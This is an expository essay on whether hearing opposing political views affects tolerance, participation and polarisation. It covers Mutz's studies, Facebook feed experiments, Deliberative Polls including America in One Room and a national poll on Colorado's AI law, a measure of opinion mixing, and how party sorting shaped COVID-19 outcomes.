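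*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that in the summer of 2020 the median American user got 50.4% of the content in their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. These figures come from platform records, which cover what Facebook showed its users but not what they heard in person.

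With all these methods, people who hear a lot of opposing views may differ in other ways from people who hear few. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning exposure at random. But their participants have agreed to take part, and the exposure usually lasts between a few minutes and a few months, whereas ordinary exposure is mostly accidental and can go on for years.

### Mutz's trade-off

Mutz published two studies in 2002 that reached contrasting conclusions. *Cross-cutting Social Networks* (Mutz 2002) used national survey data and found benefits. People who talked with opponents knew more legitimate reasons for the opposing view and were more politically tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they disliked. For example, a tolerant supporter of nuclear power would defend an anti-nuclear group's right to hold a rally. Mutz also ran a laboratory experiment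 that exposed people to views they either shared or opposed, and the results supported the idea that exposure to opposing views causes some of the tolerance.

Her study of participation found that, in the surveys from 1992 and 1996, people who heard more disagreement were less likely to vote or to intend to vote. They also took part in fewer campaign activities, such as giving money or putting up signs, and chose a candidate later. These differences remained when she compared people with similar education, interest in politics and strength of party loyalty.

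Mutz considered two explanations. Suppose a woman's sister works at a nuclear plant and her best friend campaigns to close it. She may come to see merit in both positions and be unsure what she wants, which Mutz calls ambivalence. Or she may have a firm view but keep quiet to avoid losing her friend or quarrelling with her sister.

The evidence favoured the wish to avoid conflict over ambivalence as the explanation. When Mutz controlled for people's ambivalence about the candidates, the link between exposure to opposing views and inactivity shrank only slightly. Some people were reluctant to talk politics because they disliked arguments, feared making enemies or worried what others would think. Exposure went with a sizeable drop in the intention to vote among these people, but made almost no difference among everyone else. Ambivalence itself appeared mainly in people who disliked conflict,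 so some of those who told the interviewer they were torn may have been anxious rather than undecided.

People vote in private, so it is odd that fear of conflict keeps them from voting. Mutz suggests that a colleague who asks whether you voted will then ask whom you voted for, and not voting is easier than lying.

How worried we should be depends on why the woman stays at home. If she has weighed the arguments and can't choose, she is doing what theorists of deliberation want. If she fears her friend's reaction, the town loses the opinion of somebody who understands both sides.

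These surveys questioned people only once, so they can't prove that disagreement causes inactivity. People who work on a campaign make like-minded friends there, which would produce the same pattern even if disagreement had no effect. That explanation is less plausible for voting, since people don't make friends by voting, but some unmeasured trait could still explain both the disagreement and the inactivity.

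In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), Mutz argued that the two findings imply a trade-off. Citizens who hear both sides are less likely to act politically than those who mostly hear their own, so tolerance and political activity tend not to go together.

In 2013, Mutz admitted that she had studied participation as an afterthought, using whatever questions the surveys happened to contain. Those questions all concerned taking sides in an election. She doubted that she would have found the same pattern for activities that don't lose people friends, such as joining a garden club. Someone who signs a petition against a reactor could well lose a friend over it.

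The political theorist Simone Chambers replied to Mutz's book that some citizens can listen to all sides while others campaign, and that a democracy can benefit from both without anyone having to do everything. Mutz found the idea appealing but could not see how the campaigners would learn what the listeners had learned. She thought it might work if roles were assigned at random, because the campaigners would then want, on average, what everyone else wanted. In practice, the two groups differ in their politics and backgrounds. She also worried that if people who value harmony leave politics to those who don't, candidates for office will become more extreme.

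### Later evidence on participation

The broadest test so far is evidence against a trade-off between hearing opposing views and taking part in politics. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average correlation between exposure and participation was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.05), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Even if the correlation were 0.05, differences in exposure would account for only 0.25% of the variation in participation.

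An average effect of zero can result from positive and negative effects that cancel out. Matthes and his co-authors checked for this by comparing results across topics, places, sources of exposure, and kinds of participation, and between surveys and experiments, but none of these differences explained the result. The claim that hearing opponents makes people inactive is therefore probably wrong as a general rule.

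Lee, Kwak and Campbell (2015), in *Hearing the Other Side Revisited*, found that talking with opponents was associated with more participation when a person's closest relationships were with like-minded people. Someone who argues about a reactor with her colleagues all day, but whose husband agrees with her, may go to the next meeting with better arguments. Talking with opponents may still discourage participation among people who have no such allies.

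Mutz has since revised her own account in a similar direction. For *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025), she repeated the 1996 survey before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order. Americans had come to dislike the other party much more, but contrary to many observers' expectations, they were not avoiding its supporters. The average number of political discussion partners had risen from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share of people with none had fallen from 24% to 13%. Nearly all the growth was in partners who agreed with the respondent, while the number with opposing views had hardly changed and the number of neutral partners had fallen.

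Tolerance had dropped by about 9%. People could give many more reasons for their own positions than in 1996 but hardly any more for their opponents', so the gap had more than doubled. Voting and other political activity had increased. The trade-off predicts these changes when people hear less opposition, but they were hearing as much as before. When Mutz counted allies and opponents separately, she found that the number of allies, rather than the number of opponents, was associated with voting more and tolerating less. "My previous emphasis on oppositional discussion appears to have been misplaced," she wrote.

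Suppose Ann talks politics with one opponent and two allies, while Bea talks with only one opponent. A researcher who counts only opponents would give them the same score. Mutz's index measures the balance between the two sides, so it gives them very different scores, and her results suggest that Ann is more likely to vote and less likely to tolerate the other side. If many of the 48 studies counted only opponents, that could help explain why they found no effect on average.

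Mutz acknowledges that the new survey can't establish what causes what. Intolerant people may seek out allies, or allies may make people intolerant by treating their shared views as obvious. Other changes in American politics during the 24 years between the two surveys could also have affected the results. But if the balance between talking with allies and talking with opponents matters, encouraging more conversation between opponents may be the harder way to improve it, because people dislike such conversations. Mutz suggests that people might instead talk less about politics with those who agree with them, and that shorter election campaigns would help.

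### What happens when researchers assign the exposure

Conference notes on snurb.info describe an unfinished review of research since 2010 on whether exposure to opponents reduces polarisation. About 31% of the studies found that it did, and most of these were one-time surveys. Another 42%, mainly experiments, quasi-experiments and surveys that followed the same people over time, found no direct effect. One would expect this pattern if tolerant people are simply more willing to talk to opponents.

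Individual experiments have found that exposure to opposing views can either increase or reduce polarisation. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. After a month, Republicans who followed a liberal account had become more conservative, while Democrats who followed a conservative one had hardly changed. By contrast, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a two-month experiment in which news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarisation.

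These two results can be reconciled, partly because Bail's team measured policy views and the Facebook experiment measured dislike. A person may become more set in their views on taxes while coming to think better of people who disagree. The messages also differed. A politician's post usually attacks the reader's side, whereas a news report may just describe an event from an unfamiliar angle. Kobilke describes a reaction in which people treat an attempt to persuade them as a threat to their freedom and hold their beliefs more firmly. A month of posts from the other party's politicians seems likely to provoke this reaction.

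Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, directly tested the effect of topic by pairing Democrats with Republicans they didn't know for video calls. In the first experiment, all 478 participants were asked to describe their perfect day, but only some were told beforehand that their partner supported the other party. After talking for about 12 minutes, those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who didn't. Santoro and Broockman compare this to undoing two decades of growth in affective polarisation. Three months later the effect had disappeared.

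A second experiment, with 338 people, added political topics. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others explained what they disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversation again increased warmth, but neither political conversation had a detectable effect on it. People who praised their own party also felt that their partner had listened to them less. Complaining about the other party went a little better, since it made people more likely to say that talking across party lines is important. People may find it easier to accept criticism of their own party than praise of the one they oppose.

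So the successful conversations contained very little cross-cutting exposure in Mutz's sense, because participants met an opponent but mostly didn't hear an opposing view. Only 24% of those in the first experiment who knew their partner's party agreed that they had talked about politics. Despite the warmth, participants were no more willing to vote against a candidate of their own party who violated democratic norms, or to put agreement on issues ahead of party. They were also unusual, since only 478 of the 7,756 people who completed the first questionnaire ended up in a conversation.

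Santoro and Broockman chose party loyalty as the topic because it was the only one on which they could be sure their pairs disagreed. They note that ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues. A conversation about whether a data centre should pay for its own power lines might therefore go better than one about the parties, though they did not test this.

In the largest experiment, which had 23,377 participants, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources in some participants' Facebook feeds for three months around the 2020 election. Such content made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The sample was big enough to rule out effects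 of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If ratings of warmth towards the other party had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be 2.4 points.

In companion experiments during the same election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed posts in chronological order or removed reshared posts, and also found no detectable effect on polarisation. Feeds may be a poor place to look for one. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and most of what replaced the like-minded posts came from neutral sources rather than from opponents. In Mutz's 2020 survey, only 2% of the people with whom respondents discussed politics were online contacts. The experiments are good evidence that adjusting a feed for three months does little to attitudes, but weaker evidence about the effect of arguing with a relative for years.

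Mutz thinks the workplace is the most promising setting for hearing the other side. People can't choose their colleagues as they choose their friends, most American workplaces contain roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and colleagues have a reason to stay polite because they must keep working together. The workplace may be less promising for disputes over technology, where people's opinions are often linked to their jobs. A nuclear plant, for example, is unlikely to employ many opponents of nuclear power.

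### Who turns up to a hearing

Officials who hold a public hearing on a new technology learn from whoever comes. A person with friends on both sides would want to avoid speaking there, since the friends may be in the room. In Mutz's 1992 data, the link between hearing opposing views and political inactivity seemed stronger for acts that risk confrontation, such as trying to change someone's vote, than for acts like giving money, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to Kobilke, the people least likely to hear opposing views include the wealthy, the highly educated and those most interested in politics. Education and interest in politics also make people more likely to take part.

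Suppose that 300 of a town's 1,000 residents discuss a planned data centre almost entirely with people who agree with them, while the other 700 hear both sides. If 5% of the 300 and 2% of the 700 attend the hearing, the audience will include 15 people from the first group and 14 from the second. Residents who have heard mainly one side will then make up just over half of the audience, though they are only 30% of the town. An official who asked the audience whether a compromise was possible might conclude that the town was far more divided than it is.

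This inference from studies of elections could be wrong. If the average in the meta-analysis also applies to hearings, both groups would attend at about the same rate and there would be no distortion. If Mutz's revised account is right, people at the hearing have met as many opponents as anyone else but have spent more time with allies. They would know the opposing case about as well as their neighbours do, but would be much better at stating their own.

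Nearly all of this research also defines an opponent by party or by choice of candidate. If a dispute over a reactor doesn't follow party lines, a Democrat whose friends are all Democrats may still hear plenty of disagreement about it, yet a survey like Mutz's could record her as never hearing the other side. Officials who want to know what people at a hearing have heard would do better to ask them for the strongest argument against their own position.

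They could also invite people who would not have come on their own, as James Sullivan did for his review board in Cambridge.

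## What organised deliberation changes, and for how long

Inviting people who would not have come on their own gives officials a better audience, but it doesn't guarantee a useful discussion. If most of the participants already lean the same way, group polarisation may push them further in that direction.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a small experiment in Colorado in 2005. Sixty-three people met in ten groups, most with six members, to discuss a treaty on global warming, affirmative action by employers, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the groups from the two cities ended further apart. Within each group, people came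 to agree with one another more.

### Why like-minded groups drift

One cause is a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose six neighbours all lean against a new reactor, and each knows two arguments against it and one in favour. If their arguments against it are all different, but everyone's argument in favour is that reactors emit no carbon, the group has twelve arguments against and one in favour. After an hour's talk, each neighbour has heard all thirteen. A neighbour who now opposes the reactor more strongly has reacted reasonably to what she heard, but she heard a lopsided sample of the arguments that exist.

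The other cause is social comparison. A man who considers himself a firm opponent of the reactor may find that the rest of the group opposes it more strongly and harden his position to match, while anyone with doubts stays quiet. Sunstein (2009) adds that a group cut off from outsiders can learn to discredit whatever those outsiders say, so that nothing stops its views from becoming more extreme.

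The Coloradans' anonymous opinions also became more extreme, according to *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), so they were not just saying what they thought the group wanted to hear. People designing a better discussion therefore can't rely on a secret ballot at the end to undo the effects of an unbalanced one.

The experiment had no groups that mixed liberals with conservatives, so it can't show that mixing would have prevented the drift. In an earlier study (2000), Schkade and other colleagues found that a group's starting median predicted which way it would move even when its members' views varied a lot.

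### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. It usually goes like this:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public before anyone has seen any material. Where possible, a separate control group answers the same questions.
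2. A committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The sample gathers, often for a long weekend, and the organisers assign people at random to small groups with trained moderators.
4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in private. The control group does so too, without having read the briefing or joined a discussion.

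Most of the design of organised deliberation is meant to keep the pool of arguments balanced. Random mixing brings in people from both sides, but it can't balance every group by itself. If the public is evenly split, about a third of randomly chosen groups of ten will have at least seven members on the same side. The briefing supplies the arguments that such a group lacks, the moderator makes sure the group discusses them, and the experts give members a second chance to hear them. Moderators must also keep their own views to themselves.

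Participants answer privately, which is meant to weaken social comparison. For the same reason, the groups never vote and, unlike a citizens' assembly, don't try to agree on a recommendation.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also expect the format to change how people reason. They draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a desired conclusion from reasoning towards an accurate one. She found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others. A participant who has to help write a question for an expert has some reason to care whether the question is good.

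### America in One Room

The most ambitious American test took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from around the country and a control group of 844. All but three of the 526 participants finished. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, which stayed the same all weekend. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the discussions.

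Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the proposals as cases of extreme partisan polarisation. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. In each party, most members who took a side also had to be on the same side as the party's members at the end of the scale.

The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The 2021 article reports that the movement was statistically significant on 19 when the researchers compared answers before and after, and on 20 when they also allowed for changes in the control group. (Their 2024 follow-up gives only the figure of 20.) Both counts include a proposal on a Pacific trade agreement, where the narrowing was not significant but the two parties ended up on the same side.

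These are the average ratings for six of the proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting migrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
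| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these changes are large for one weekend, and they show that participants were not just repeating their parties' positions. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and the share of Democrats who supported the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21%.

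But the parties seldom met in the middle. On refugees, the Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who moved further from the centre. Both parties turned against the bond for newborns, and the gap between them shrank partly because Republican support was already so low that it had less room to fall. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, defines polarisation as a shift of a group's average towards the nearer extreme. By that definition the Democrats polarised over refugees, even though that question counts as one of the weekend's successes.

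Participants who had started at 0 and those who had started at 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of that movement is automatic, since someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards. But the same was true of people at the extremes in the control group, and the difference between participants and the control group was significant on every proposal.

The weekend also reduced affective polarisation. On a 0-to-100 warmth scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings changed by less than one point. People who had held extreme positions on many issues warmed the most. The ten Republicans with the most extreme answers raised their ratings by an average of 24 points, though this is a very small sample.

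This seems to contradict the result of Santoro and Broockman's video calls, in which talking about the parties produced no detectable warmth. The gain in Dallas was also bigger than the 9 degrees from their chats about a perfect day. Fishkin and colleagues credit equal status, a common goal, cooperation and institutional backing, which psychologists have long thought necessary for contact between groups to reduce prejudice. That is plausible, because writing a question together gives opponents a goal other than beating each other. But people in Dallas also spent three nights in the same hotel, and the experiment can't separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of spending time together.

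### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, went back to both groups in July 2020 and twice more around the November election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the deliberators' averages:

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | July 2020 |
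|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Nearly three quarters of the shift on immigration had disappeared, and even more of the shift on foreign policy. Health was the exception, but its initial shift had been small. The overall score was still 0.09 points more liberal than at the start, but no lasting effect remained after adjusting for changes in the control group. The new warmth towards the other party had also largely faded.

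Voting intentions, however, differed between the deliberators and the control group in October 2020, more than a year after Dallas. Among the deliberators, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 percentage points. In the control group the gap was 3.8 points, close to the actual result.

Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend set off a "civic awakening". They say deliberators went home more interested in politics, followed the campaign more closely, felt more sure that their opinions were worth hearing, and went on learning. In July 2020 they were better than the controls at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, a gain they had not shown straight after the weekend. Their policy views also predicted their votes better than the controls' views did, so a habit of voting on the issues survived even though the opinions faded.

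Some of the difference between the two groups may come from who was in them. The deliberators had agreed to give up a weekend and travel to Dallas, while the controls had only agreed to fill in questionnaires. Before anyone deliberated, the deliberators' average policy score was 0.33 points more liberal than the controls', which is more than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved them. The deliberators were also better educated, and their group had 5 percentage points fewer Republicans and about 3 percentage points more Democrats. If people voted for their own party, this partisan imbalance would account for about 8 points, or a third, of the 24-point difference between the two voting gaps.

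The proposed mechanism is also too weak to explain the rest. The researchers estimated how much of the effect on voting operated through each part of the awakening. The clearest contribution came from the change in policy views over the weekend, which raised the probability of a Biden vote by only about 2 percentage points.

The sceptical reading doesn't explain everything either. Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their party, policy views, opinions of both candidates and other characteristics before the weekend. It predicted the deliberators' votes well, except that people with slightly liberal scores, between 3 and 5, chose Biden more often than predicted. The weekend probably did affect these people in the middle, but it is hard to believe that it produced anything like a 24-point swing.

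Other evidence suggests that changes in opinion can last longer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform covers about 500 people who deliberated online about how the US runs its elections. Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions after their release rose from 50% to 65%, then fell to 58% three months later. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling places rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. All of these lasting changes were significant against a control group. About half of each shift remained, but three months is much less than ten, and the follow-up summarises only selected findings. People may also have firmer feelings about who should be allowed to vote than about a trade agreement.

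How much the fading matters depends on what the deliberation is for. Fishkin and colleagues argue that it matters little when a government only wants advice, because the useful judgment is the one participants reach at the end of the weekend, when they have just heard both sides. Nobody expects a jury to remember the evidence a year later. This is a fair point about the quality of the advice, but a government that follows it still has to answer to everyone who did not take part. The political theorist Cristina Lafont has asked why those people should feel represented by a sample whose members have changed their minds. If even the participants return to their old opinions, a rule that depends on their considered judgment may have little public support by the time it takes effect.

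One answer is to let many more people deliberate. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues describe an online platform that moderates group discussions. It gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompts quiet members, intervenes when language becomes uncivil, and asks the group whether it has covered both sides before moving on. Nearly 1,000 people used it to discuss climate change in 104 small groups, and participants generally rate it at least as highly as human moderators. Running more groups is now cheap, but recruiting people who want to join them may be expensive.

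### Deliberating about AI

In October 2025 the Stanford lab ran a national Deliberative Poll on the proposals in Colorado's artificial intelligence law. The law covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a flat, rather than chatbots. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that organisations using high-risk systems had to assess the systems' impact, tell people before using one to make such a decision, and explain the decision afterwards. Colorado has since replaced the law.

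According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI at work, in health care and in housing, consumer rights, and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. These subjects suit deliberation because people can understand the rules without knowing how the software works. A tenant and a landlord, for example, can both understand a rule about explaining why a rental application was refused, and experts can tell them what providing an explanation would cost.

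The size of the samples limits which shifts the researchers can detect. If changes in people's answers on a scale of 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3 points, the national sample would have to shift by about 0.55 points more than its control group, and the Colorado sample by about 1.1 points more, before the researchers could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. In Dallas, only about 15 of the 52 party shifts (two parties on each of 26 proposals) were as large as 1.1 points, so the Colorado sample could miss most changes of the size seen there. If the Colorado sample split evenly into Democrats, Republicans and independents, each group would have about 17 members.

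Convergence between the parties may also be a poor measure of deliberation's effect. In Dallas, the parties came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not classed as extremely polarised. If the parties have no settled positions on who should be liable for a biased hiring tool, the gap between them is small to begin with, and a discussion could change many minds without moving either party's average.

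### Who changes places with whom

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called opinion mixing that would detect such changes. It shows whether people have changed places relative to one another.

Suppose four people rate a rule on AI in hiring. Before the discussion Ann gives it 1, Ben 3, Cal 7 and Dee 9. Afterwards the four ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7. The average is still 5 and the spread is smaller, so a conventional study would report that the group converged. But there is more than one way to get there:

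| | Before | Everyone moves halfway to the average | People change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cal | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dee | 9 | 7 | 4 |

If everyone moves halfway to the average, Ann is still the strongest opponent of the rule and Dee its strongest supporter, and they may have moved only out of politeness. If people swap positions instead, Ann now supports the rule and Dee no longer does.

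Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), distinguishes these cases. It is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order, minus the number whose order reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. A lower τ means more mixing. When everyone moves halfway, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. When people change places, three pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so τ is 0.

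Goyal and colleagues calculated it for two large online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, drew more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss online safety in virtual worlds. The second, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Deliberators changed places more than controls did on 97% of the 71 questions in the first poll and 93% of the 44 questions in the second.

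The spread of opinion changed less predictably. People in the control groups consistently moved closer together in their views, although they had only answered the same questions twice. The deliberators came together on some questions and moved apart on others. Without a control group, researchers could easily credit deliberation with a convergence that would have happened anyway. This may help explain why the literature is so divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review by Caluwaerts and others of eighty papers, which found about as many reports of deliberation increasing polarisation as reducing it.

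More mixing is evidence against the idea that deliberation moves everyone in parallel, but it doesn't prove that anyone reasoned well. Tired or confused people ticking boxes at random would also produce mixing. To find out more, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from the transcripts of a 2021 event at American colleges, which had 617 participants in 116 groups. The more a group's members spoke in favour of a proposal, the further the group's opinion moved towards it. The link was stronger when speakers justified what they said, for instance with an example, but not when they brought in new information. The link also held, a little more weakly, for people who said nothing on the subject.

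Random box-ticking would not produce that pattern. However, the theory of a one-sided pool predicts that groups will move towards whatever most of their speakers support, and these groups did so even though they were mixed and had balanced materials. A group that happened to have several good speakers on one side may have drifted much as the groups in Boulder did. The event had no control group, so it can't show whether the speeches changed opinions or expressed opinions that were already changing.

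### Who accepts, and what does the work

Even when people are invited at random, those who accept are not a random sample. Pollsters can correct for age or party, but correcting for openness to persuasion is harder. Suppose half the public would move 2 points after a weekend of discussion and the other half wouldn't move at all. The average shift across the public would be 1 point. If persuadable people are twice as likely to accept, they make up two thirds of participants, and the measured shift would be 1.33 points.

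Fishkin and colleagues checked for this in the Dallas data and found that, before the weekend, deliberators and controls were almost equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly. This supports the comparison between the two groups, but it gives less assurance that the results would hold across the country, because everyone in both groups belonged to a standing panel of people who had agreed to answer surveys.

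Random selection doesn't make participants equal in the discussion itself. In Europolis, a Deliberative Poll on European Union policy, working-class participants scored lower on a standard index of the quality of contributions. Explicit justification raises the score, and it was also associated with larger shifts in the college groups. If a patient's story carries less weight than a lawyer's three reasons, the discussion could reproduce some of the inequality that random selection was meant to remove.

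There is some evidence on which part of the treatment changes minds. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment inside a Deliberative Poll around New Haven, Connecticut, on whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one in Tanzania as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. An agency that posts a balanced leaflet to every household should therefore expect little change in opinion.

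Discussion seems to be necessary, but nobody has shown which features of a good discussion matter most. Unlike the Colorado groups, the Dallas groups were mixed, had balanced briefings and trained moderators, questioned experts, and met for a whole weekend. Any of these differences could explain why the parties in Dallas moved closer together while Boulder and Colorado Springs moved further apart. Testing this would require giving some like-minded groups the same briefings, moderators, experts and time, and leaving some mixed groups to talk by themselves. The test would be worth doing because organisers of a public meeting can easily provide a balanced leaflet and a moderator, but would find it hard to bring in equal numbers from both sides.

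## How a dispute over technology becomes a fight between parties

Organisers can bring together equal numbers of people from both parties for a discussion, but most people never attend one. They learn what to think about a technology partly from politicians they already trust. Democrats and Republicans had had years to learn their parties' positions on the proposals that most divided the voters in Dallas. Parties have no such positions on a technology when it is new, and these develop through party sorting.

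### How sorting happens

Suppose a state is considering a rule that AI systems must pass an outside test before hospitals use them. At first few voters have an opinion, and the rule has supporters and opponents in both parties. Then the governor makes the rule a campaign promise, and her main rival attacks it as red tape. Voters who have never thought about hospital software now know which side their party is on.

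Many voters will follow their party's position. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge generous and harsh welfare proposals. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which version their party supported, they tended to support it too, whatever it contained, and believed they were judging it on its merits. Matthew Levendusky found in *The Partisan Sort* (2009) that when American voters' views didn't fit their party, they more often changed their views than their party.

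A busy person who agrees with a party about most things can reasonably guess that she would agree with it about hospital software. But if a million people make the same guess, their opinions together contain little more information than the governor's alone, like those of the newspaper readers in the jury example.

Organisations then choose sides. A nurses' union endorses the governor, and a software trade association donates to her rival. Each gives its party experts, draft amendments and money, and the party's next candidates are already committed to its position when they run. A legislator who agrees with the other party may lose donors and face a primary challenger, and a voter who does so may have to explain herself to her friends. These risks make people less willing to admit it if the outside test turns out to be useless or essential.

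The effect on the rule's chances is easy to calculate. Take 100 voters, 50 in each party, of whom 60 favour the rule. Let a and b be the numbers of supporters and opponents in the first party, and c and d the same numbers in the second. The correlation between party and opinion is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here it runs from 0, when party predicts nothing, towards 1, when party predicts everything.

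| Supporters in first party | Supporters in second party | Total support | Correlation with party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 36 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 60 | 0.24 |
| 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60 | 0.82 |

With 30 supporters in each party, the rule has a majority in both. With 50 in one party and 10 in the other, just as many voters want it, but it fails wherever both parties must agree. Even a little sorting can have this effect, as the middle row shows. If six people in one party come to support the rule and six in the other stop supporting it, it loses its majority in the second party.

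### What sorting cost during the pandemic

Many rules and programmes also depend on ordinary people cooperating. COVID-19 vaccination provides the best evidence of what happens when willingness to cooperate divides along party lines. In 2021 surveys, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to want the vaccine or to report having had it.

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) linked records of 538,159 deaths among people aged 25 or over, from 2018 to 2021, to voter files from Ohio and Florida. The voter files dated from 2017, so nobody in the study had chosen a party because of the pandemic. The study used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, county and age group would have died without COVID-19, and counted deaths above that number as excess deaths.

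| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The second period began when every adult in both states could get a vaccine. The 95% interval for the gap in that period is 6.0 to 9.3 points. The gap was larger in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in counties with the highest rates.

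The timing is the strongest reason to suspect that differences in vaccination caused the gap. If Republicans had just been in poorer health, they should have died at higher rates in the first year too. But Wallace and colleagues did not know who was vaccinated or what anyone died of, and they could not adjust for income, race, insurance or existing illness. One of these factors might have mattered more once the Delta variant spread. The gap also appeared mainly in Ohio, with small and mostly insignificant differences in Florida, and among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had more excess deaths. Differences in vaccination alone would not predict either result.

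The contrast between the states may partly reflect how the study identified party members. It used party registration in Florida and voting in a recent party primary in Ohio, and primary voters are probably more committed partisans. The size of the gap is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), estimated it at 10.4 points.

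Party differences in behaviour began before the vaccines. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites research using location data from 15 million smartphones, which found less physical distancing in Republican counties and linked it to more infections and deaths there. Wallace and colleagues found no gap between individual Republicans and Democrats in that period. Both findings can be true, because people in a Republican county may catch the virus from each other whichever party they support.

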